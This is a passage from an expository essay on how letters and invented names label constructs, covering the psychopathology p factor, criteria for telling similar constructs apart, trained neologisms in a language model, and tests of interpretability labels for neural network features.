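The best-studied modern example of a letter used as a name is p, the general factor of psychopathology (mental disorder). People who meet the criteria for one disorder often meet the criteria for others. In 2012 Lahey and colleagues fitted a general factor to diagnoses such as depression, anxiety and substance use. Two years later Caspi's group fitted one that also covered psychotic symptoms, and named it p.

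Caspi and colleagues recall that the name p was "a nod to g". They had noticed that disorders correlate much as test scores do, and thought that disorders might likewise share causes. So p was never a neutral name, since anyone who knew about g could guess what it was meant to be.

Their 2023 article shows how the extraction works. They used interviews to score 2,066 eighteen-year-old twins from England and Wales on twelve sets of symptoms, from alcohol dependence to hallucinations. Every set correlated positively with every other, with correlations ranging from .04 to .50 and averaging .23.

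A single factor for all twelve fitted poorly, so the researchers first grouped the symptoms into three factors. Externalizing covers conduct problems, attention problems and dependence on alcohol, cannabis or tobacco. Internalizing covers depression, anxiety, eating problems and reactions to trauma. Thought Disorders covers delusions, hallucinations and other unusual experiences. p summarises the correlations among these three factors, just as one factor summarised the three statements about parties in the first section. The loadings on p are .61 for Externalizing, .88 for Internalizing and .79 for Thought Disorders. Multiplying .61 by .79 gives .48, the correlation between Externalizing and Thought Disorders.

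Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so this version of p could hardly have failed to fit. Caspi and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to a model with three correlated factors and no p. The two models have identical fit statistics, so the fit can't be evidence that p exists.

In the more popular version, the bifactor model, each symptom loads on p directly and also on a second factor that covers only its own group:

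symptom score = a × p + b × leftover factor + error

Here a and b are the symptom's two loadings. The leftover factor for depression and anxiety, for example, contains what those symptoms share with each other but not with symptoms in general. The bifactor model fitted the twins' data better by the usual statistics, but those statistics tend to favour bifactor models, as Caspi and colleagues acknowledge.

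This model has also produced a jingle, because researchers often use the names "Externalizing", "Internalizing" and "Thought Disorders" for both the ordinary factors and the leftover ones. But ordinary Internalizing includes what depression and anxiety share with other disorders, and the leftover version excludes it. Among the twins, hardly anything remained, as the Internalizing symptoms had an average loading of only .23 on their leftover factor and none of these loadings was clearly different from zero. Caspi and colleagues recommend the name "p-free Internalizing", which is clumsy but distinguishes the leftover factor from the ordinary one.

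### Comparing p across models

Some critics suspected that p was a by-product of the bifactor model. Caspi and colleagues answered by calculating the twins' p scores in seven ways and correlating the results. The table shows four of the seven:

| | Standard bifactor | Bifactor, leftover factors may correlate | Bifactor, no leftover thought factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three factors, then p** | .99 | .79 | .95 |
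| **Standard bifactor** | | .80 | .93 |
| **Bifactor, leftover factors may correlate** | | | .69 |

Across all seven models, the correlations ranged from .69 to .99. Caspi and colleagues describe them all as very high and conclude that the models rank people similarly.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because every p score is computed from the same twelve numbers. Suppose that all twelve sets of symptoms correlated .23 with one another. A plain average of the twelve would correlate .99 with an average in which six of them counted double. The average of any six sets would correlate .64 with the average of the other six, even though the two share no symptoms. This comparison is rough, because the real correlations are uneven and factor scores are not simple averages, but it suggests that a correlation of .99 is easy to get and that .69 reflects a large difference in how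 the models weight the symptoms.

The loadings show where that difference comes from. In the standard bifactor model, the average loading on p is .53 for Internalizing symptoms and .34 for Externalizing symptoms. When the model allows the leftover factors to correlate, the averages are .35 for Internalizing and .52 for Externalizing. The first p mostly reflects distress, while the second reflects misconduct and drug use more than distress. A reader cannot tell from the letter alone which p a study used.

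Caspi and colleagues also found that p had much the same relations with seven possible causes or correlates of disorder, including poverty, childhood IQ, maltreatment and inflammation, whichever model they used. They take this as evidence that the meaning of p doesn't depend on the model. But Externalizing, Internalizing and Thought Disorders also had similar relations with these variables, apart from a stronger link between poor self-control and Externalizing. If the seven variables barely distinguish three factors that researchers agree are distinct, similar relations with them can't show that two versions of p are the same. A better comparison would use a variable that misconduct and distress predict differently.

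Caspi and colleagues conclude that most models give a similar p when applied to the same people and symptoms. They call this conclusion conservative, and it is well supported. They add that p might differ at other ages, in other ethnic groups, or with other symptoms.

### Comparing p across samples

In *What Is the General Factor of Psychopathology?*, Levin-Aspenson, Watson and colleagues (2021) compared bifactor models across three large American data sets, two from population surveys and one from a clinical project. The models generally fitted well and their loadings were strongly congruent, yet the interpretation of the general factor, p, varied with the sample and the method. They concluded that p lacked a definition clear and general enough for building a measure of it.

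Factors can be strongly congruent and still be interpreted differently, because congruence is high whenever all the loadings are positive. In the twins' data, the two versions of p whose scores correlated only .69 had a congruence of .87.

Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro (2023), in *Defining the p-factor*, report that the loading of thought problems on p has ranged from .26 to .97 across the literature. In the 2014 study that introduced the letter, p correlated .997 with a factor for thought disorder, so the two were nearly the same variable under different names. In a study where the loading is .26, p must be mostly something other than thought problems.

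Southward and colleagues tested five ideas about what p is. They gave interviews, questionnaires and intelligence tests to 1,833 American adults, and correlated p with each candidate:

| What p might be | Correlation with p |
|---|---|
| **Neuroticism (frequent negative emotions)** | .88 |
| **Impairment in daily life** | .88 |
| **Impulsivity** | .87 |
| **Thought dysfunction** | .78 |
| **Cognitive ability** | -.25 |

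The top three correlations are all higher than the .84 between grit and conscientiousness. If that correlation alone made grit a jangle, then p would have to be the same thing as neuroticism, and also the same thing as impairment and impulsivity. Southward and colleagues instead combine the three, suggesting that people often feel bad, respond impulsively, and suffer impairment as a result. This process is plausible, but its three parts make it an odd interpretation of a single factor.

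The ranking of the candidates is also uncertain. The study excluded people who had ever had a psychotic disorder, and it measured thought dysfunction with one short questionnaire without correcting for measurement error. Both probably lowered the figure of .78. The interviewers who made the diagnoses also rated impairment, which may have raised the correlation for impairment. Caspi and colleagues still favour disordered thought as the core of p.

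A p score also depends on who describes the symptoms, and when. *Branched-chain amino acids linked to depression in young adults* used seven p scores for the same twins, including one from teachers at age 12, one from the twins at 14 and one from their co-twins at 17. The scores correlated between .10 and .53, so a finding about one p score may not hold for another. These correlations don't prove that the scores measure different things, because people change over five years and every rating contains error.

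In practice, researchers give the name "p" to whatever general factor their analysis produces. The factor's content depends on the symptoms, the people, the raters and the model, so p can refer to different factors in different analyses. Treating these factors as interchangeable because they share a name is a jingle fallacy.

### How a letter came to name a cause

The harshest critics, Watts, Greene and colleagues (2023), argue in *A critical evaluation of the p-factor literature* that researchers treat p, a statistical summary, as a real, causal entity. They also say that researchers mistake good fit for validity, that general factors replicate poorly, and that the literature neglects models in which no single dimension summarises all disorders. They doubt that p is useful even as a summary.

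In one such model, the symptoms cause one another. Van Bork and colleagues (2017) raised this possibility and warned that research on p might repeat the history of general factors in intelligence research. Suppose that poor sleep makes people tired and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, with a correlation of .60 at each step. If nothing else connects them, poor sleep and poor concentration will correlate .36 (.60 × .60). A single factor with loadings of .60 for sleep, 1.00 for tiredness and .60 for concentration reproduces all three correlations exactly. A researcher could call that factor p and look for genes that influence it, although no hidden cause produces the three symptoms.

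Caspi and colleagues, whose article came out seven months before the critical review, concede much of this. They write that factor analysis can't show whether p is a shared cause of the disorders or a shared consequence, and that there may be several causes. For them, the real evidence for p comes from people's life histories. In a New Zealand study that followed people to the age of 45, those with higher p scores had developed disorders earlier, had them for longer and had more kinds. This is a good reason to study disorders together, but several overlapping causes could also produce the pattern.

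Yet the same article calls p "a latent manifestation of shared causal factors" and quotes a journalist who called it the dark matter of psychiatry, descriptions few people would apply to a total. Caspi and colleagues also added up the twins' symptoms instead of extracting a factor, and for the most part these totals had relations with the seven variables very similar to the factor's. "Total symptoms" would have been a duller name than p but a safer one, because readers know that a total depends on what goes into it.

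### Training a new word into a model

Psychologists could have described p and parmia in ordinary language, but some researchers suspect that ordinary language isn't enough for language models. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and models have different concepts. It proposes inventing words for human concepts that people want to teach a model and for a model's concepts that people need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to be informative.

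Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way of doing this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model stores an embedding for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and copied an unrelated word's embedding as its starting embedding. They then used the new word to fill the blank in a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" and attached the request to hundreds of ordinary questions.

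Each question came with two answers, one that showed the concept, such as a one-sentence answer, and one that didn't, usually the kind the model would give by default. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, to make the first answer more likely both in absolute terms and relative to the second. Because the rest of the model didn't change, the new word could only come to mean something the model could already respond to.

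This reverses the order in which sparse autoencoder features get their names, because the researchers choose the examples and introduce the name with them. The word means whatever the examples have in common, which may not be exactly what the researchers had in mind.

### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model, Gemma, about its new word. Gemma described a word trained on wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training included no descriptions of the word. The model could have made this up, so the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and checked whether it had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation.

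They trained words for seven concepts on 2,100 examples each and tested them on 100 new questions. They scored each wording by how much it closed the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers. For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training answers averaged 1.2, so closing 98 per cent of that gap means answers of about two sentences.

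| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long answers** | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| **Short answers** | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| **One-sentence answers** | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| **Frequent use of "like"** | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| **Flattery** | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| **Refusals** | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| **Wrong answers** | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | 92% | 83% | 39% |

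The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The descriptions did nearly as well on average, even though Gemma had never seen these words defined. To produce each description, Gemma answered twelve questions about the word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the replies into one instruction. Gemini could also have picked up the concept from the style of the replies, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect it did for the word that made Gemma say "like" more often. To that extent, the procedure resembles automated labelling.

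The score of 127 per cent for wrong answers shows a limit of plug-in evaluation. The description included instructions to reply with a random word or a random string of characters, but the training answers came from a strong model that presumably wrote proper sentences with mistakes in them. Gibberish is certainly wrong, so it scores even higher for wrongness, but it isn't the concept in the examples. Plug-in evaluation can show that a description has a similar effect to the word on one measure, but not that the two mean the same thing.

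In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the coined word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the coined word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works for models but makes little sense to people.

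Asking for "a record answer" had no effect, so not every odd word produces the result. But "a text answer" closed 60 per cent of the gap, about as much as "lack" did (65 per cent), so a model may shorten its answers for various odd requests. An everyday word can affect a model in ways its ordinary meaning doesn't predict. This is a problem for feature labels too, because people read them in the ordinary sense even when a model wrote them.

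### What an invented name costs

The new words in Gemma apparently began with some meaning, though invented names are supposed to start with none. The researchers initialized the word for short answers with the embedding of "accurate", and after training the model's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single". These synonyms seem to come from the starting words rather than from the training. The names carried a hidden meaning, as "parmia" did, though here nobody had intended it. Starting the same word from several different embeddings would show how much of its meaning comes from the training examples.

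Most of the concepts in the experiment also had good names already. Hewitt and colleagues trained five more words on subjects such as islands and payments. On a scale from 0 to 2, answers prompted by the new words averaged 1.79 and answers prompted by a plain description of the subject averaged 1.82, so a new word adds little control where people can describe the concept.

One concept came closer to needing a new word: answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no everyday word for this property and can't easily recognise it. Gemma succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the trained word, compared with 28 per cent when given five examples in the prompt. For short answers, however, examples did better than the trained word (92 per cent against 74). The result for higher-probability answers is the best evidence for the proposal, although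 the researchers still defined the concept themselves rather than discovering one of the model's own concepts and learning it.

A trained word can also be useful to a model but mean nothing to a person. Anyone who uses it in a report has to explain it in ordinary words, which bring back their usual associations. Gemma also can't use the new word in its own answers, because the researchers added it only to the words the model can read. So far, the word is useful only for giving the model instructions.

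Invented names also make jangles harder to spot. A psychologist who sees "grit" and "perseverance" will at least wonder whether they overlap, but the names "parmia" and "boldness" give no reason to wonder. Two teams could train separate words for the same concept, and readers couldn't tell from the names. The embedding searches that found candidate jangles among personality scales would be little help, because the search model has no learned meaning for a newly coined word. Psychologists are already arguing over whether to prune the existing names, and a habit of coining words would probably add more.

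Letters and invented words are most useful when they stand for a procedure that others can follow. Spearman's g had one, and so does a word trained into Gemma, because the word's training examples fix its meaning more precisely than any description. For p, the procedure would specify the list of symptoms, the rater, the people's ages and the statistical model. "The general factor of twelve self-reported symptom scores at age 18" is too long for a title, but it clearly distinguishes the factor from one based on a teacher's ratings of twelve-year-olds.

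## Tests that a label should pass

A coined name can mislead as easily as an everyday one, so researchers have to check what either kind of label refers to. Psychologists have published criteria for comparing two constructs. Tests for labels on parts of a neural network are newer, and labels have done poorly on several of them.

### Ten criteria for comparing constructs

*Sibling Constructs* (Lawson and Robins, 2021) lists ten ways in which two constructs can overlap. "Sibling" constructs are closely related but not identical. Lawson and Robins would rather researchers described how two constructs overlap than argued over whether they are the same. Their main example is self-esteem (how much people value themselves) and grandiose narcissism (which involves arrogance and a sense of entitlement). In 1996 Baumeister and colleagues treated the two as interchangeable and, drawing mostly on research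 about narcissism, warned that raising people's self-esteem could be dangerous.

The first test is to compare the label's definition with those of similar constructs. For example, people can like themselves without feeling superior to anyone, so self-esteem and narcissism overlap only in part. This comparison needs no data and can reveal that a new label names an old idea, but it shows only what researchers meant to measure.

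Researchers then list the other variables each construct should correlate with and compare this list with the actual correlations. Theory links self-esteem to health and happiness, and narcissism to aggression and failed relationships. In a 2018 study that Lawson and Robins cite, both constructs correlated positively with extraversion and positive moods, but antagonism correlated .50 with narcissism and -.36 with self-esteem.

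The most familiar criterion is the correlation between the two measures. As a rough guide, Lawson and Robins suggest that siblings typically correlate between .20 and .60, and that correlations of .80 or more often indicate twins. Self-esteem and narcissism correlate in the .30s and .40s. But Lawson and Robins warn against relying on the correlation. Anxiety and depression correlate as highly as .70, yet they differ in theory and in neurobiology. Tests of unconscious prejudice correlate only .17 to .25 with questionnaires about prejudice, perhaps partly because the tests are unreliable. Grit and conscientiousness correlate at .84, which would make them twins by this guide, but the accepted facets of conscientiousness correlate about as highly with one another.

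Researchers can also analyse the items from both scales together. If a model with a separate factor for each scale fits no better than one with a single factor for all the items, the scales may well measure one construct. A better fit for two factors is less informative, because items from the same questionnaire also share a format and wording style. Lawson and Robins knew of no such comparison for self-esteem and narcissism.

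Incremental validity is hard to interpret even without measurement error. Narcissism is more strongly related to aggression once researchers control for self-esteem, presumably because this removes ordinary self-confidence from the narcissism score. But controlling for one construct can also remove a central part of what defines the other. If racism and sexism both express a belief that some groups are better than others, a racism score that controls for sexism no longer measures what most people mean by racism.

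The remaining criteria, development and causes, usually require following people for years. On average, self-esteem rises from adolescence to middle age while narcissism falls, but researchers would have to track both in the same people to learn whether individuals who gain one lose the other. More useful evidence comes from a study of causes in children, in which parents' overvaluation of their child predicted later increases in narcissism and parents' warmth predicted later increases in self-esteem. Different causes are good evidence that two constructs are distinct, but a shared cause is weak evidence that they are the same, because one cause can have many effects. Two constructs can also be related because one causes the other, or because one is a passing state and the other a lasting trait, like a bad mood and neuroticism.

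Lawson and Robins give no rule for combining the ten results, and they use the word "sibling" broadly. They count self-control questionnaires and tasks as siblings because the definitions are similar, although the scores hardly correlate. They also cite evidence that the two share considerable genetic influences, which is a reason to study them together but not to substitute one score for the other. They describe grit and conscientiousness as siblings in one passage and as a case of jangle in another. They are firm, however, that the field should reject a new construct's name if researchers can distinguish the construct from an existing one only by that name.

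### Predicting where two scales should differ

*Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) proposes a stricter way to compare two scales' correlations with outside variables. Researchers often predict only the direction of each correlation, for example that both scales will correlate positively with aggression. Confirming these predictions doesn't show whether the scales differ. Blötner wants researchers to predict which scale will have the stronger correlation, and to include some variables whose correlations with the two scales should not differ.

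Two researchers tested whether scales for everyday sadism and subclinical psychopathy, a milder form of psychopathy, measure different constructs. Aggression and the pursuit of dominance are central to sadism but peripheral to psychopathy, so sadism scales should have correlated more strongly with both than psychopathy scales did. The correlations were similar, which suggested a jangle fallacy, where two names are used for the same construct.

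Such tests need many participants. Suppose two scales correlate .40 with each other, and .10 and .20 with an outcome. In Blötner's simulations, 500 people were too few to detect that difference reliably and 950 were enough. A small study can therefore make two distinct scales look like a jangle. A very large study can make a jangle look like two distinct scales. With 4,000 people and two scales that correlate .80, even correlations of .10 and .12 with an outcome differ significantly.

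An invented example shows why these outside correlations matter. A company gives its staff two questionnaires, "assertiveness" and "dominance", and the scores correlate .80. The table gives their correlations with five other variables:

| | Assertiveness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **Talkativeness** | .45 | .45 |
| **Experience of leading teams** | .40 | .35 |
| **Job satisfaction** | .25 | .20 |
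| **Anxiety** | -.30 | -.25 |
| **Arguments with colleagues** | .10 | .40 |

The scales look like duplicates on the first four variables, but only dominance correlates much with arguments. This can happen even though the two scales correlate .80 with each other. If assertiveness correlates .10 with an outcome, dominance can correlate anywhere from -.52 to .68 with it. Measurement error in the assertiveness scores is an unlikely explanation, because it would have weakened their other correlations too. Dominance alone predicts 16 per cent of the variation in arguments, and the two scales together predict 29 per cent. Among equally dominant employees, the more assertive ones argue less.

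Lawson and Robins recommend comparing whole profiles of correlations with a figure called the double-entry intraclass correlation:

similarity = 2 × sum of (a − m)(b − m) / sum of [(a − m)² + (b − m)²]

Here a and b are the two scales' correlations with the same outside variable, and m is the average of all the correlations in both profiles. The result is 1 only if the profiles are identical, whereas an ordinary correlation is also 1 when one profile exceeds the other by a constant. The published figure for self-esteem and narcissism is -.05, so their profiles are unrelated. For assertiveness and dominance it is .86.

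Whether .86 indicates a jangle depends on the cut-off. Blötner attributes a cut-off of .60 to Lawson and Robins and notes that earlier studies of jangle used about .90. He proposes one that varies from case to case:

cut-off = 1 − d / t

In this formula, t is the number of outside variables and d is the number of those variables for which the two scales' correlations differ significantly. If only the difference for arguments is significant, the cut-off is 1 − 1/5, or .80. The two scales exceed it, so by this formula they are a jangle. A company that accepted this result might use the dominance scale to choose its supervisors and end up with more arguments.

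A more basic problem with the formula is that every difference researchers find lowers the cut-off, which makes a jangle easier to declare. If they find none, the cut-off is 1, which no pair of scales can exceed. Two perfect duplicates compared on 20 variables would show about one significant difference by chance, giving a cut-off of .95. Blötner himself treats a cut-off that high as a sign of poorly chosen variables.

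The formula would make more sense if d were the number of differences that researchers had predicted. If a theory predicts differences on 5 of 20 variables, the cut-off is .75, and a profile similarity above .75 counts against the theory. Even then, one failed or successful prediction can matter more than the overall figure, as the arguments in the example show. Blötner acknowledges that his formula is simple and that choosing what to compare is very subjective, and he invites others to improve the method.

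### Testing a label on new text

McCann proposes comparing a feature with its neighbours to check whether a label fits one feature better than another. An older test, from before researchers labelled sparse autoencoder features in large numbers, checks whether a label fits at all. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawn at random from the best-scoring 0.6 per cent.

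If a label is right, the neuron should fire on everything that fits it and on nothing else. To test the first part, Huang and colleagues had another language model write words and phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. The neurons fired on 64 per cent of them on average. One neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". To test the second part, they collected text on which each neuron fired, and only 50 per cent of it fitted the label.

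These labels had all scored at least .80 in the original evaluation, which used only ten passages for each neuron: five on which it was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages exposes the mistake is about 0.5 per cent. Testing the neuron on new text written to fit the label would expose the mistake almost immediately.

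The labels still contained real information, since they predicted essentially nothing when Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons. The test can detect labels that are too broad, too narrow or wrong, but it can't show whether the network uses the neuron for anything the label describes.

Vague labels are also hard to test. More than 30 per cent of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It isn't clear whether the label covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test, so their figures don't reflect this problem. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

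### Random networks and random directions

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance results. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers who study neural networks should run a similar check by applying their method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and seeing whether the results look just as good.

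Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. A judge then saw passages with certain words marked and used the label to decide whether the feature had fired on those words.

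In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a single-layer network. Scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with new random numbers every time the word occurred.

The last result suggests why random networks score so well. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on a single word. If that word is "cat", the label "the word *cat*" is accurate and its high score is justified. The experiment therefore shows that a high average score is no evidence that a network has learned the concepts in the labels, even though the labels may be accurate.

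Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they still mostly responded to only one or a few. This measure separates the two kinds of network better than the label score does, but it can't replace the label score, because the meaningless features from the scrambled embeddings also had a very wide spread.

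Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and introduced randomness into the autoencoder. In one version, each direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least .80 with its starting point throughout training. A language model labelled 200 features from this restricted autoencoder and 200 from a fully trained one, and a judge used the labels to sort passages. The judge's accuracy was .87 for the restricted autoencoder and .90 for the fully trained one. In a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, the restricted autoencoder scored .73 and the fully trained one .72.

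The restricted version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of .80 to its starting point can also have a similarity of .60 with a useful direction at right angles to that point (.80² + .60² = 1). Training could also change when each feature fired, which is what the labels describe. When Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised and froze the half of the autoencoder that controls firing, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above .70. Label scores can therefore detect largely random firing, but they are little help in judging whether the model uses a feature's direction.

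Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions. They present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

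### Changing the network

If a label describes what part of a network does, changing that part should change the output in the way we would expect from the label. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between two runs. For example, the model runs on "The year after 2023 is", but with selected neurons set to the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should output 2001.

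One study used tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. It compared choosing which neurons to swap by label, at random, and by how closely a neuron's activity tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, choosing by label worked no better than choosing at random. Labels about numbers did better than random choice, but far worse than choosing by activity. Berg and colleagues made no such comparison when they steered "deception" features.

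These failures may be partly due to the neurons rather than the labels. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour as predicted, so the relevant information was probably spread over hundreds of neurons. A label can correctly describe what a neuron responds to even if the neuron has little effect by itself. Méloux and colleagues describe a related problem, in which removing a component that matters doesn't change the behaviour because other components do the same job. A lack of effect is therefore weak evidence against a label. Passing a test isn't conclusive either, because exhaustive studies of small networks have found several incompatible explanations that pass the same tests.

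A feature may respond differently from what its direction suggests. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a small artificial model with 22 known features. In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 had a closely matching direction, but 2 of the matches (9 per cent) never fired when the known feature was present. The same was true of 3 of 18 matches (17 per cent) in a poorly trained one.

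The two failures in the well-trained autoencoder arose because the model had stored some pairs of features as exactly opposite directions. Bal counted a direction as a match whichever way it pointed, so one direction matched both members of a pair. But the direction fired for only one of them, because a feature's strength can't be negative. Subtracting the direction still produced the other member in the model's output, so a person could use the direction to steer the model but not to monitor it. Bal found the same kind of failure in one of seven matches in a published autoencoder for GPT-2, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

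*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines how researchers choose which features to change. Researchers usually rank features by how closely their activity is associated with a behaviour across many prompts. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of .349 as the next word in "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to .403.

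The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose two activations are always equal in ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it doesn't affect the output. Ordinary text can't reveal this, because the two activations differ only when someone changes one of them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that researchers can't use data of this kind to determine the size or even the direction of an intervention's effect unless they can rule out certain ways the model might respond.

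Guo and colleagues therefore recommend using the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each activation would change the output. It takes one extra calculation per prompt. Across four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where there was any effect. Predictions from the features' correlation with the output were right in 17 to 35 per cent of those cases. These scores can fall below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the correlational method often predicts no change because it uses only the last position in the prompt. The gradient became unreliable when the researchers steered a feature much more strongly than its normal activity.

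Guo and colleagues tested ways of choosing features, not the wording of labels. A feature that affects the probability of "Turkish" might represent Turkey, languages or something else. To test the label "languages", a researcher would have to predict that the feature affects prompts about other countries but not prompts about Turkish food. Blötner recommends the same kind of prediction for questionnaires, in which some variables should differ and others should not.

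### What psychologists have and network researchers lack

Researchers who study neural networks can quickly test the predictions a label implies. They can run a model thousands of times on the same text, changing only one feature, whereas psychologists can't change only a person's narcissism and repeat the test. Network researchers can also compare a trained network with a random one. Psychology's nearest equivalent to that comparison is the embedding search, which shows how much of a questionnaire's structure a model can recover from the wording.

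But Lawson and Robins's first criterion, comparing definitions, is hard to apply to features. Psychologists usually define narcissism before they write items for it, so critics can check a scale against its definition, though these definitions are often vague and psychologists disagree on them. A language model writes a feature's label based on where the feature fires, and there is no earlier definition to check the label against.

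Researchers also disagree about what makes something a feature of the model, and Bal's opposite pairs show that a feature's direction and its firing don't always correspond. Korznikov and colleagues could count the features their autoencoders missed only because they had made the features themselves, and nobody has a full list of the features in a real model.

Imperfect labels can still be useful for forming hypotheses. Huang and colleagues accept this even for the labels they criticise, as long as people know the error rates before making decisions, and Guo and colleagues likewise think discovery scores are useful for finding candidates. The results support using labels to form hypotheses about what a neuron or feature responds to, since a label that is right about half the time is far better than none when there are 100,000 features to search. The support is weaker for hypotheses about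 what a neuron or feature does, because the labels did no better than chance on most of Huang and colleagues' tasks.

How accurate a label must be depends on how it will be used. Marks and colleagues improved their profession classifier with rough labels about gender, but they could check the result on biographies balanced for gender. Someone who builds a lie monitor on a feature labelled "deception" may have no such check, and would learn that the label was wrong only after the monitor missed a lie. A researcher can safely use labels to pick 50 candidate features from a dictionary, provided she tests each one on new text and by intervention before reporting what it does.
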